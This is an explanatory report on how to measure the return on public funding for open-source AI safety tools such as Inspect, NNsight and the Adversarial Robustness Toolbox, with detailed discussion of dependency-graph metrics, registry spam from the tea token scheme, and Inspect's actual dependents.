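# Measuring the return on public funding for open-source AI safety tools

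## Publicly funded AI safety tools and what counts as a return

Open-source software comes with a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the code. Companies and governments rely on it heavily. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (Osborne, Sharratt and colleagues, 2024) cites an industry estimate that about 96% of codebases contain some. Volunteers maintain a large part of it. The discovery in 2021 of a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java logging library, strengthened the case for paying maintainers with public money, which several governments now do.

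Some public money goes to open-source AI safety tools, which are used to evaluate AI models, study their inner workings (interpretability), or attack them to find weaknesses (red-teaming). It is hard to tell whether this money pays off. The tools are free and don't require registration, so there are no sales to compare with the cost and no complete list of users.

### Three tools

Inspect is a framework for evaluating large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government then called the AI Safety Institute, wrote it and released it on 10 May 2024. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024), this was the first time a state-backed body had led the development of such a platform and released it for wider use.

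An evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has three parts, according to the documentation. A dataset holds the questions, each with a target answer or guidance for grading. A solver puts each question to the model, sometimes with extra steps, such as asking the model to criticise its own first answer. A scorer then marks the result. In one sample evaluation, the model reads short stories in which a character moves a sweater or a pair of boots from one place to another. It has to work out where the object was at the start, or where a character will look for it.

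The interpretability example is NNsight, the software library of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project at Northeastern University in Boston. Researchers use it to write code that reads or alters a model's internal calculations while the model is producing an answer. Large models need more computing power than most universities own, so the project also runs shared copies of them. Researchers can send their experiments to these copies from a laptop or run the same software on their own machines, according to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds the project and described this kind of access as previously unavailable in academia.

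The third tool, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), is a library for attacking machine-learning models and for defending them. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* lists four threats that it covers:

- evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that the model gets it wrong;
- poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data;
- extraction, in which the attacker copies a model by sending it many queries;
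- inference, in which the attacker recovers private information about the training data.

A sticker that makes a vision system take a tank for a school bus is a case of evasion.

Public money came to ART late and covered only part of the work. IBM started the project, whose code repository dates from 2018 according to Ecosyste.ms' *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. IBM's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* acknowledges partial support from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under contract HR001120C0013, in which the "20" stands for fiscal year 2020. The money came from a programme on deceptive attacks, and DARPA's *GARD* lists ART as one of four public outputs, alongside a test platform called Armory, a set of images for studying adversarial stickers, and teaching material from Google. Bruce Draper, who managed the programme, said in Air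 & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme had taken an existing IBM library and "made it better".

### Packages, registries and dependencies

Programmers share software in published units called packages, which people install from public stores called registries. A single command installs Inspect from PyPI, the main registry for the programming language Python.

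Most packages need other packages to run. *Armory*, the test platform from DARPA's programme, is a Python library built on ART and on PyTorch, a general library for machine learning. ART is therefore a dependency of Armory, and Armory is a dependent of ART. A package that needs Armory also needs ART, even if its author has never looked at ART, and is called a transitive dependent of ART. The reach of a package is the number of packages that depend on it, directly or transitively.

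Registries publish these relations, which makes reach easy to count. Reach works best for software that other software builds on, but many safety tools are end-use tools, which people run for the results. An evaluator who writes the story test above as a private script uses Inspect as intended but adds nothing to its reach, because they have published no package. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, hoped at the release that others would run their own safety tests with Inspect and would also adapt and build on it, but reach can measure only the building.

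### How governments pay, and what a single tool costs

Governments pay for software through grants, through contracts, or by employing the people who write it. A grant supports work the recipient has proposed, while a contract buys defined work. DARPA's *Baseline Model Contract (Large Business)*, for example, requires the contractor to carry out the tasks in an attached statement of work.

In practice, these forms of funding overlap. The European Commission's Next Generation Internet initiative has given hundreds of grants of €5,000 to €50,000, but it pays them out as recipients reach agreed milestones, much as a buyer would. Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund signs contracts of €50,000 or more for maintenance as well as new development. NSF announced its award for NDIF as a grant, but the federal record lists it as a cooperative agreement, a grant-like award in which the agency stays involved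 in the work.

The form of payment matters to an evaluator because milestones and statements of work provide a list of promises to check. Osborne and colleagues warn that such a check may measure only compliance. A project can deliver every agreed feature and still find no users. Software written inside government has neither a price nor a funding agreement to check against.

For all three tools, the public cost figures cover more than the tool itself. The UK AI Security Institute says it receives £66 million per financial year, which pays for more than 100 technical staff, tests of new models and much research besides Inspect. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the institute in the 2025 settlement, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) added £120 million in October 2026, again for the institute as a whole. In its annual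 report, DSIT (2026), the department that housed the institute, calls Inspect an international reference point for AI evaluations, but the report's overview of the year does not say what Inspect cost. Spending on the institute as a whole is also about to become harder to track, because Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and so out of DSIT's accounts.

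The American figures relate a little more closely to individual tools. NSF announced $9 million for NDIF and had committed $6,191,643 by August 2025, up from $1,609,400 at the start, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a commercial copy of the federal award record. The award runs until April 2028, so the difference from the announced sum does not necessarily mean a cut. It covers the shared computers, the software library and a national training programme, with no breakdown between them. For ART, IBM's acknowledgement names the contract but gives no sum. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) provides the nearest budget figure, the $10 million that the Pentagon requested for the whole DARPA programme in fiscal 2024. Researchers from five organisations worked on that programme.

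The choice of cost figure can affect the calculated return more than anything else. If five engineers worked full time on Inspect and each cost £150,000 a year with overheads (both numbers are invented), the tool would cost £750,000 a year. An evaluator who divided the benefit by the institute's £66 million instead would get a return 88 times too small.

Funders differ in how easily they can report what each project received. The Sovereign Tech Fund can state that Log4j received €596,160 in 2023 because it signs a separate contract for each project. Next Generation Internet has funded more than 1,200 projects but keeps no central register of amounts, dates and aims, and one of its coordinators described exact funding data as very hard to find. Data-protection law also makes it awkward to publish payments to individuals.

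### Defining the return

For a company, return on investment is the ratio of net income to the money put in. A government that gives software away earns no income from it, so the numerator has to be the value that the software has for the people who use it or benefit from it. Only the part of that value that the funding brought about should count:

**return = (value with the funding − value without it) ÷ cost**

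On this definition, a programme breaks even at 1, and a return of 3 means $3 of added value for each $1 spent. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is the value without the funding, and most of the disagreement will be about it. Suppose $1 million of public money goes into a tool that saves its users $10 million of work. If the tool would have saved them $8 million without that money, the return is 2, but an evaluator who forgets to subtract the $8 million will report 10.

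Any estimate of the return on DARPA's funding of ART should subtract what would have happened without it. ART existed about two years before the DARPA contract, and IBM's own team leads its development, so IBM might have paid for some of the same work itself. The return on DARPA's money is the value of the improvements that would otherwise have come later or not at all, and ART's total popularity is a poor measure of that value.

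Whether an experiment run on NDIF would have happened without the award probably depends on the size of the model. If NSF was right that academics had no comparable access to the largest models, few experiments on them would have happened otherwise. Experiments on small models could have happened anyway, because researchers can run those models on their own hardware with other libraries.

The return on Inspect also depends on whether one is evaluating the decision to write it or the decision to publish it. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models and needed some framework for that work whether or not it shared the code. In evaluating the decision to write Inspect, the institute's own use counts as value and the engineers' salaries count as cost. For the decision to publish, only the value to others counts, and the cost is limited to documentation, support for outsiders and whatever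 else openness requires. The return on publishing Inspect could be very high even if the return on writing it were mediocre.

The numerator can also be negative. Osborne and colleagues list ways money may harm a project: developers may rush out features and introduce security flaws, volunteers may lose interest once others are paid, and the project may come to depend on a single funder. The return also depends on whose benefits are counted. British taxpayers pay for Inspect, and a laboratory in another country may gain from it. A treasury might leave that gain out, whereas an evaluator who cares about AI safety in general would want to include it.

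### From money to safety

Public money can make AI safer only through several steps. It pays for work such as writing and repairing code, which produces a tool that people use. Some users learn something that changes a decision, such as whether to release a model. The changed decision then has to prevent some harm. Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed, and each kind of measure tracks a different step.

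| Step | What it would look like for Inspect | Measures that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Salaries of the engineers who write it | Budgets, contracts, award records |
| Activity | New versions, repaired bugs, answers to users' questions | Data from code repositories, measures of community health |
| Use | A laboratory runs a test with it, or publishes a package that needs it | Downloads, dependents and reach, lists of named users |
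| Changed decisions | A developer delays a release or adds a safeguard after a test | Interviews, case studies, published test reports |
| Safety | Fewer or milder failures of AI systems in the world | Records of incidents, and these only loosely |

Community health, in the second row, means a project's ability to stay maintained, which evaluators judge from its contributors, responsiveness and activity. The table omits two other families of methods because they do not observe a step. Comparisons between funded and unfunded projects estimate how much of some later step the money caused. Valuation puts a price on use, often the replacement cost, which is what it would cost to write the software again. Replacement cost does not reflect the last two rows, since a library costs the same to rewrite whether or not anyone acted on its results.

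Less data is available for the outcomes towards the bottom of the table. Code repositories record activity by the minute, and registries count downloads automatically, but no comparable system records when a company changes a decision. For example, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), the institute director's list of ten achievements, reports that governments, companies and academics around the world use Inspect and its sister tools. It also reports that the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic and helped to get weaknesses fixed. The first achievement is about use and the second is about changed decisions, but the review does not connect them, so a reader cannot tell how much the open-source tools contributed to the fixes.

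### Sorting the effects

The chain follows only the line of effects that a safety funder cares about most. Funding has other effects, and Osborne and colleagues offer a scheme for sorting them. Two of them belong to the group that evaluates Next Generation Internet for the European Commission, and one works for the agency that runs the Sovereign Tech Fund. They call effects on the funded project and its contributors internal, and effects on the packages and people that depend on it external. Either kind can be direct or indirect, and social, economic or technological. The entries below are some of their examples.

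| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Social: contributors stay, less burnout. Economic: paid time for developers. Technological: faster responses, more secure code | Social: users' trust. Economic: savings for adopters. Technological: stable interfaces, security updates |
| Indirect | Social: new leaders, better governance. Economic: developers' value on the job market. Technological: common standards | Social: collaboration between projects, training. Economic: new firms and jobs. Technological: research papers, patents |

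DARPA paid for internal, technological improvements to ART. An external effect followed when IBM and the Pentagon's AI office made the Hardened Extension of ART, a version for military uses such as drones and surveillance (described in *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*). NDIF's training programme is meant to have an external social effect, which a count of NNsight's dependents would not measure.

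The scheme fits safety tools imperfectly. Osborne and colleagues designed it with ordinary infrastructure in mind, and by security they mean flaws in software. A safety tool is mainly meant to affect the AI models tested with it and people who may never hear of it. These effects can be classed as external and indirect, but that puts them in the same cell as patents and job creation, and an evaluator who gives every cell equal attention could give them far too little weight. Starting from the aims of the funding, as Osborne and colleagues advise, would partly correct this.

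They also divide effects into short-term (within a year), medium-term (one to three years) and long-term (after three years). Early effects, such as a burst of new code, are the easiest to see and to attribute to the funding. Later effects matter more for most public aims, but they are harder to attribute because many other things have happened to the project by then. Inspect became public and the NDIF award began in May 2024, so the evidence about either is still short- or medium-term at the end of 2026. DARPA's programme, which funded ART, was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon asked for no more money for it in 2025. ART is therefore the only one of the three tools for which an evaluator can already examine what remains after the funding stops.

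## How dependency graphs score a library's reach

Funders can count dependents before a grant to find libraries that a lot of other software relies on, and after it to see whether more developers have started building on the tool. They can also use the count to find similar unfunded projects for comparison. The count comes from a dependency graph, a map of which packages need which others, and it can change a lot depending on how the analyst draws and scores the graph.

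### From declared requirements to a graph

A Python package ships with a metadata file that lists the other packages it requires. Each requirement gets its own line, and only the other package's name is compulsory, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Core metadata specifications*. The package's author can also attach conditions. In an example from the guide's *Dependency specifiers*, a program needs pywin32 only on Windows.

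Some requirements are optional. If a program can export its results as a PDF, its author can list a PDF library as an "extra", and the installer will fetch that library only for users who ask for the feature. Python reserves the extra names "test" and "doc" for software that developers need to run a package's tests or build its documentation.

To turn these lists into a graph, the analyst draws a node for each package and an arrow, or edge, from it to each package on its list. An invented registry contains packages A, B, C, D and T. B, C and T depend on A, and D depends on B. T is a tool for evaluating AI models, and no package depends on it.

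| Package | Needs | Direct dependents | Transitive dependents | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | B, C, T | D | 4 |
| B | A | D | none | 1 |
| C | A | none | none | 0 |
| D | B | none | none | 0 |
| T | A | none | none | 0 |

D's author listed only B, but anyone who installs D also gets A. Indirect links like this make up most of a real graph. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) reports that among packages on npm, the JavaScript registry, that had any dependencies, the median package had 2 direct ones, yet half had at least 21 transitive ones. When the left-pad package suddenly disappeared from npm, more than 5,000 transitive dependents broke, including some whose maintainers hadn't known they needed it.

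Counting only direct dependents can understate a library's reach. *Python*, the Python fund page of the open package index ecosyste.ms, lists about 33,700 dependent packages for requests, a library for fetching data from the web, but only about 6,000 for urllib3. Requests needs urllib3, so every package that needs requests needs urllib3 too.

The analyst also has to decide which arrows to draw. If T needs A only for an optional feature, and the analyst leaves out optional dependencies, A's reach falls from 4 to 3. *Small World with High Risks* (2019), a security study of npm, defines one version of reach that counts ordinary dependencies and another that adds direct development dependencies, which programmers need only while they work on a package.

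Development dependencies matter a great deal for end-use tools. *On the Impact of Micro-Packages* (2017) reports that mocha was the most depended-upon package on npm, with 41,570 dependents. Mocha has so many because developers use it to test their own code, then publish that code as packages that list mocha as a development dependency. People who evaluate AI models rarely publish packages, so the tools they use gain few dependents this way.

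About 60% of npm packages in the same study had no dependents, and so a reach of zero. T would share that score with abandoned experiments and half-finished projects, and an analyst could not distinguish T from these using the graph alone.

### Reach and PageRank

Written as a formula, the reach of a package p is

**reach(p) = Σ o(p, q), summed over every other package q**

where o(p, q) is 1 if p appears anywhere in q's tree of dependencies and 0 if it doesn't. Each dependent adds exactly 1. It makes no difference whether q calls p on every line or once a year.

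PageRank gives more credit for some dependents than for others. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, the founders of Google, published it in 1998 as a way to rank web pages, on the principle that a page matters if pages that matter link to it. Analysts of software put dependencies in the place of links. In its usual form, the formula is

**PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q), summed over the direct dependents q of p**

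N is the number of packages, L(q) is the number of packages that q directly depends on, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Every package gets a base share of (1 − d)/N plus a portion of the rank of each package that directly depends on it. Because each rank depends on others, the computer starts with equal ranks and repeats the calculation until they settle. A package with no dependencies, like A, can't pass its rank on, so its rank is usually spread evenly over all packages.

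In the five-package registry, A scores about 0.47, B scores 0.20, and C, D and T score 0.11 each. The order is the same as for reach, and T ties with C and D, the two ordinary packages that nobody builds on.

The two measures give different results when packages have many dependencies. If D needed ten packages instead of one, B would receive only a tenth of the rank that D passes on, although B's reach would still be 1. That seems reasonable, since D then relies on B for a smaller part of its work, but it also makes PageRank sensitive to how developers divide their software into packages. Andrew Nesbitt, who runs Ecosyste.ms, points out in *The mismeasure of open source* (2026) that a Rust team might publish forty packages where a Python team would publish one, and that the links among those forty inflate their PageRank. Something similar may have happened in *Structural and Connectivity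 Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (2025), a study of the main Java registry in which versions of one annotation package ranked highest. The study interprets this as evidence that the package plays a critical role, but it could just as well result from giving each version its own node.

### The Criticality Score

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, publishes a score that mixes dependents with nine other inputs. The software engineer Rob Pike devised the formula, which the Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index* writes out as

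**C = (1/Σαᵢ) × Σ αᵢ × log(1 + Sᵢ)/log(1 + max(Sᵢ, Tᵢ))**

Here Sᵢ is the project's value on input i, αᵢ is that input's weight, and Tᵢ is the threshold at which a project gets the maximum score for that input. The default weights and thresholds come from *Criticality score*, the documentation by the Securing Critical Projects WG, which maintains the score.

| Input | Weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
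| Age of the project, in months | 1 | 120 |
| Months since the last update | −1 | 120 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 |
| Organisations that contributors belong to | 1 | 10 |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) per week | 1 | 1,000 |
| Releases in the last year | 0.5 | 26 |
| Issues closed in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Issues updated in the last 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| Comments per issue in the last 90 days | 1 | 15 |
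| Dependents | 2 | 500,000 |

The logarithms compress large differences. A project with 1,000 dependents gets 53% of the maximum for that input, even though reaching the maximum takes 500,000. Dependents have a weight of 2 out of a total of 8.5, so they can contribute at most about 0.24 to the score.

The formula's count of dependents is also a rough stand-in. By default, it counts how often commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, mention the project. The working group concedes that this is "hack-ish" but chose it because it works for languages such as C, which have no package graph. OpenSSF (2022) acknowledged that such a count can include only open-source dependents, not companies' private software. Reach and PageRank have the same gap.

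T could get a fairly high criticality score with no dependents if it had many contributors and a busy issue tracker. This makes the score a poor measure of what a grant achieved. Grants pay for commits, releases and answers to users, each of which raises the score directly, so a funded project's score would rise even if nobody new had used the software.

### A model of maintenance and reach

In May 2026, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and the nearby institute fortiss published a model built for choosing which packages to support. Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, started from the idea that better upkeep of a package helps everything that depends on it. They therefore multiplied the two quantities:

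**impact(p) = change in the maintenance score of p × (reach of p + 1)**

The 1 is there because they also count the package itself.

Tsakpinis and colleagues take their maintenance score from the "Maintained" check in OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated set of checks on code repositories. The score runs from 0 to 10 and reflects commits and issue activity over the previous 90 days. They simulated an improvement by setting a package's score to 10, and a regression by setting it to 0. They then divided each package's impact by the total for all packages to get its share.

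Suppose that A has a maintenance score of 6, T has 10, and B, C and D have 5 each.

| Package | Score now | Packages counted | Improvement (score goes to 10) | Regression (score goes to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| T | 10 | 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 |

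A gets half of the total in both scenarios. T gets 0 for improvement because its maintenance score is already at the maximum. Neglecting T would raise its improvement score, but only to 10, whereas A's could reach 50. The calculation does not include what T is used for, so T would still score 0 if three governments used its results to decide which AI models to allow.

For the real registry, Tsakpinis and colleagues began collecting data on 17 February 2026. This took about five days because GitHub and a download-statistics service limit the rate of queries. They started with 742,762 packages and ended with 718,750, linked by 2,070,814 dependencies. They took each package's requirements, including optional ones, from its latest version. Then they ranked the packages in each scenario and counted down from the top until the packages made up 80% of the total impact.

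The combined list contained 730 packages, or 0.10% of the registry. These accounted for 80.01% of the modelled improvement and 82.15% of the modelled regression. The researchers also drew 10,000 random sets of 730 packages, and none came close to those shares. That result was almost certain, because so few packages have substantial reach. Still, under this model, a funder who cares about the health of Python software in general could cover most of the effect with a list short enough for a small team to read.

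### How existing support programmes compared

Tsakpinis and colleagues then scored three existing ways of supporting maintainers. Tidelift sells subscriptions to businesses and pays maintainers according to which packages its customers use. The study included only the packages that Tidelift supports fully. The Ecosyste.ms Python fund pools donations and distributes them among packages it identifies as critical using its own dependency data. GitHub Sponsors lets people donate to individual developers and projects, and the study counted a package as supported if the owner of its repository had ever received a donation.

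| Selection | Packages | Share of improvement | Share of regression | Distinct maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by modelled impact | 730 | 80.0% | 82.2% | 12,255 |
| Tidelift | 277 | 22.7% | 38.7% | 1,119 |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 38.0% | 1,001 |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 36.7% | 6,504 |

The 730 packages had a built-in advantage, since the researchers chose them with the same formula they used to score them. Comparing the three programmes is more informative. Ecosyste.ms got about as much modelled impact from 97 packages as GitHub Sponsors did from more than 20,000. Donors on GitHub Sponsors choose people and projects they know and like, and these are often not the packages deep in everyone's dependency tree.

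The shares reflect which packages each programme chose, not what its money did. The simulation gives every supported package a perfect maintenance score, however much or little its maintainer received. The Ecosyste.ms fund reported distributing $29,431.47 among 105 projects, an average of about $280 each, which is unlikely to buy a year of good maintenance. Tsakpinis and colleagues say that the two extreme scores are bounds for comparing selections and don't establish the effect of real support, so an evaluator can't use the 25.9% as the numerator when calculating a return.

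By the study's count, 42.6% of the 730 packages had a single maintainer. Almost all (96.6%) listed contact details, but only 33.6% linked to a donation platform. The lack of donation links would be a serious obstacle for a donation scheme and a smaller one for a government agency that signs contracts. The researchers excluded another 26 packages with comparable reach because they listed no code repository and so had no usable maintenance score.

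### Choosing between reach, PageRank and downloads

The choice of measure changes which packages rank highest. Tsakpinis and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between PageRank and download counts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A package can therefore have many downloads but little structural importance, or the reverse. They preferred PageRank as their baseline partly because PyPI had dropped download statistics from its site over doubts about automated downloads and caching.

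They also compared PageRank with their own measure. The top 730 packages by PageRank would have covered 69.71% of the modelled improvement, about ten points less than their list. For regression, the PageRank list covered slightly more, 84.64% against 82.15%. The two lists shared 425 packages, or 58% of each. PageRank was therefore good at finding packages whose neglect would spread widely but less good at finding packages with room to improve, which is expected because it uses no information about maintenance.

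Treating all links as equal is probably the model's biggest simplification. Tsakpinis and colleagues chose it deliberately because they had no tested weights, and they mention tracing which functions call each other as a richer alternative. With equal links, a package that can't start without A and one that uses A for an optional chart each add 1 to A's reach. A package abandoned in 2015 also adds 1 if it is still on the registry.

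### The reply from Ecosyste.ms

Nesbitt responded within days in *Showing our work* (2026), where he states his conflict of interest, says he hadn't known about the test, and adds a test of his own. Besides the 97 packages in the study, Ecosyste.ms keeps a longer list of 523 Python packages that it considers critical. Nesbitt ran that list through the published model and found that it covered about 64% of the improvement impact and 76% of the regression impact. The list contained 333 of the study's 730 packages, and 165 of the 204 that mattered most for regression.

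Nesbitt regards the overlap as validation because two groups had worked independently and arrived at similar lists. This is only partly convincing, because both groups assumed that dependents show which software matters, and both used the same kind of data. Their agreement is good evidence that they counted competently but much weaker evidence for the assumption. Nesbitt also correctly calls his fund the most efficient of the three per package, but short lists have an advantage here because the packages with the greatest reach come first. The 97 packages averaged 0.27 percentage points of improvement each, while his own list of 523 averaged 0.12, close to the 0.11 of the study's list.

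Nesbitt's criticism of the maintenance score is more damaging to the model, and he makes it even though the model reflects well on him. Small packages such as six, colorama and idna are near the top of the improvement ranking, each with a maintenance score of 0 and between 90,000 and 200,000 dependent packages. Nesbitt describes them as "finished rather than abandoned". Six, for example, helps code run on both Python 2 and Python 3, and Python 2 no longer changes. Ninety days without a commit is a good sign in such a package. A funder who followed the ranking from the top would start by offering money for work that may not need doing.

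Nesbitt still defends the number of dependents as the best available signal of use. GitHub stars remain after people stop using a package, and automated systems keep downloading old packages, but the number of dependents drops when developers switch to something else. This is an advantage, although the number drops only if those developers publish a new version without the old requirement.

*The mismeasure of open source* explains that a compression library written in C may be in every web browser yet have only a few dozen recorded dependents, because C programmers often copy code into their projects without declaring it where an index would look. Dependency graphs also miss much of the use of an end-use safety tool if its users mostly write private scripts. In both cases, analysts tend to write a zero where they should write "unknown".

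Data on code repositories can close part of this gap. Ecosyste.ms also maps 292 million repositories to the packages they install, and many of those repositories were never published as packages. The Python testing tool pytest has about 26,400 dependent packages but 290,000 dependent repositories. A count of dependent repositories would include users of T who put their evaluation scripts on GitHub with a list of requirements, but companies and security agencies that test unreleased models will mostly not do that.

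### How people fake dependents

Dependent counts are easy to inflate because most registries let anyone publish a package for free, and declaring a dependency takes one line. If A's maintainer published 45 empty packages that list A as a dependency, A's dependent count would rise from 5 to 50, and its improvement score from 20 to 200.

Until 2024 few people had a reason to fake dependents. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?*, looked for earlier evidence of the practice and found none. Then a cryptocurrency project called tea offered to pay for dependents. Max Howell, who had written the popular installer Homebrew and made nothing from it, co-founded tea to reward maintainers of open-source software. According to Nesbitt's history of the project, *What happened to tea* (2026), its system gave every package a score called teaRank, modelled on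 PageRank, and paid more tokens for a higher score. To claim a package, its owner added a file named tea.yaml containing a digital wallet address.

A trial version of the tea protocol opened in February 2024, offering points that were supposed to become tokens later. The number of packages published on npm each day soon rose to more than seven times its normal level. By August, researchers at the security company Phylum estimated that between 613,000 and 667,000 of the 890,000 new npm packages published in six months were tea spam, according to DevClass's *Npm overflowing with Tea spam*. Most of the spam packages did nothing. Scripts assembled their names from word lists, and the packages declared dependencies on one another to raise their scores. Smaller amounts of spam also reached PyPI, the Ruby registry RubyGems and the Rust registry crates.io.

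Wyss, De Carli and Davidson (2025), in *Spilling the Tea*, examined a copy of npm from March 2025 with 3.9 million packages. They flagged a package as likely spam if it met three conditions:

- it first appeared in 2024 or later;
- it had at most 350 downloads a week, npm's own upper estimate for what bots alone produce;
- it contained a tea.yaml file or depended on other spam.

A second search for packages by the same accounts brought the total to 207,101. These included 98.6% of all packages registered for tokens. Most were still available for download.

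As the wave continued, security researchers at Amazon found over 150,000 packages from a coordinated token-farming campaign on npm between late October and 12 November 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. Different teams' estimates don't add up to a consistent total because each team used its own definition and registries were deleting packages while they counted.

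Tea suspended its rewards in November 2025, but some people were still farming months later. OSV's *MAL-2026-3668* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records a new case from May 2026. When official trading in the token began that June, its price fell by 75% in the first hour.

The most useful result for anyone who counts dependents comes from Swierzy and colleagues, who used stricter criteria to identify 71,710 fake packages on npm and found no mistakes in a random sample of 100 that they checked by hand. Fakes made up 532 of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents, but none of the 1,000 with the most direct and transitive dependents combined.

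The likely reason is that the packages at the top of a transitive ranking have so many dependents that a spammer with a few thousand can't get near them. Wyss and colleagues found only seven highly popular packages registered with tea, and those seven accounted for 327,745 apparently genuine dependents. A small safety tool's count is much easier to distort, since a dishonest maintainer could turn thirty dependents into three hundred in an afternoon. Fake packages also list popular libraries among their requirements, which inflates the absolute reach of honest projects.

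### Defences

Tea had built defences into its score. It limited how much influence a package could pass to its dependencies, and it checked for sudden growth in the width or depth of a package's tree of dependents. These defences don't seem to have worked well. When Swierzy and colleagues inspected the projects with the highest teaRanks on the trial network, most had already disappeared from npm or been replaced by a security placeholder.

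Registries can make publishing harder, as RubyGems did when it tightened its limits on new packages and blocked the accounts responsible for the fakes. Registries can also share lists of known fakes. The Amazon team reported its finds to OpenSSF, which gave each package a public identifier within about 30 minutes on average. An analyst can exclude every package with such an identifier before counting.

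Other checks need only public data. Swierzy and colleagues repeatedly found packages with thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week, and such packages are almost certainly fraudulent. Download counts are also easy to inflate, so the researchers advise checking how several measures changed over time, which is harder to fake. They also suggest counting how many projects known to be genuine depend on the package, directly or through other packages.

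Counting the accounts that publish the dependents, instead of the packages themselves, would help too. Wyss and colleagues traced the 207,101 likely spam packages to 5,442 accounts. That is about 38 packages per account, compared with about 2 for the apparently legitimate packages. One cluster of 157 accounts had published 38,064 packages. Counting accounts would have removed most of the inflation, although a spammer can open more accounts.

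Swierzy and colleagues consider manual assessment the most resilient method. It is impractical for a registry with millions of packages, but most safety tools have few enough dependents that an evaluator can open every one and check who wrote it and what it uses the tool for. A funder that plans to reward growth in dependents should budget for this review from the start, because the reward tempts people to inflate the count, as tea's did.

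## What dependents, downloads and named users show about Inspect

In a dependency graph, Inspect can look just like the invented tool T. In September 2025 Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai* (Inspect's name on PyPI) listed no dependent packages or repositories, but 1,939,719 downloads in a month. People had built on Inspect even though the page listed no dependents. The downloads also can't be read as a count of users, because Inspect did not have almost two million of them.

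### Dependents that the index missed

The zeros were partly a mistake, because Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, can't run without Inspect. JJ Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* described the collection as built on top of Inspect when the UK AI Security Institute released it in 2024. The release of 23 November 2026 requires Inspect 0.3.285 or later, according to the institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026).

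Inspect's own repository contradicts the count of zero dependent repositories. It contains an example program whose requirements file lists inspect_ai, and Ecosyste.ms had read that file. Taken literally, this makes the repository a dependent of Inspect, so the count should be at least one.

One possible cause is out-of-date data. Ecosyste.ms had refreshed Inspect's package record on 2 September 2025 but had last read the requirements files in its repository on 26 April 2024, two weeks before the public release. If it treated other repositories the same way, it would have missed those that adopted Inspect later. Old data can't explain why it missed the example program, but spelling might. The example and Inspect Evals both write inspect_ai with an underscore, while the package's name on PyPI has a hyphen. PyPI treats these as the same name, but an index that matched names exactly would not.

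PyPI has no reliable list of dependents either. In *Can I see what other packages list mine as a requirement?*, an older thread on the Python developers' forum, the answer was "No, but also sort of, yes". Early packaging tools didn't record dependencies. PyPI relies on the uploading tool to send them, and it stores one list per version even though the files in a version can have different dependencies. The most accurate method was to download the files and read the metadata inside. An evaluator assessing one safety tool can check the packages likely to depend on it this way in a day or two.

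Such a check finds dependents from outside the institute. Habib, Fourrier and Wolf (2025) list Inspect in *lighteval 0.13.0* as a requirement of lighteval, the evaluation toolkit of the AI company Hugging Face, and as the preferred way to run tests. The chip company Groq publishes openbench, which PyPI's *openbench* describes as a benchmark library built on Inspect. AstaBench, a set of tests for AI research assistants, also requires Inspect. DepScope's *astabench* (2026) reports only 79 downloads a week for it, but it still adds 1 to Inspect's reach, as lighteval does.

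The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Extensions* lists 26 add-ons. The institute made 5 of them, and Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, made 9. The other 12 come from other organisations and individuals, including the AI safety groups METR, Redwood Research and Transluce. Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, which made one each, had already worked with the institute on Inspect Evals. Jason Gwartz, who made two, probably worked at the institute, because the Ecosyste.ms record of people who reported problems with Inspect includes an account called jasongwartz-aisi. That leaves 8 add-ons whose makers have no obvious tie to the institute. Some entries are not strictly dependents, such as an extension for the code editor VS Code that helps people write tests.

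The registry has a similar concentration. PyPI's *JJ Allaire* page lists 15 projects under his account, and 12 of the 14 other than Inspect extend it or work with it. Splitting a large tool into smaller packages is good practice, but an evaluator who wants to know whether outsiders build on Inspect should count publishers as well as packages, as they would to filter out spam.

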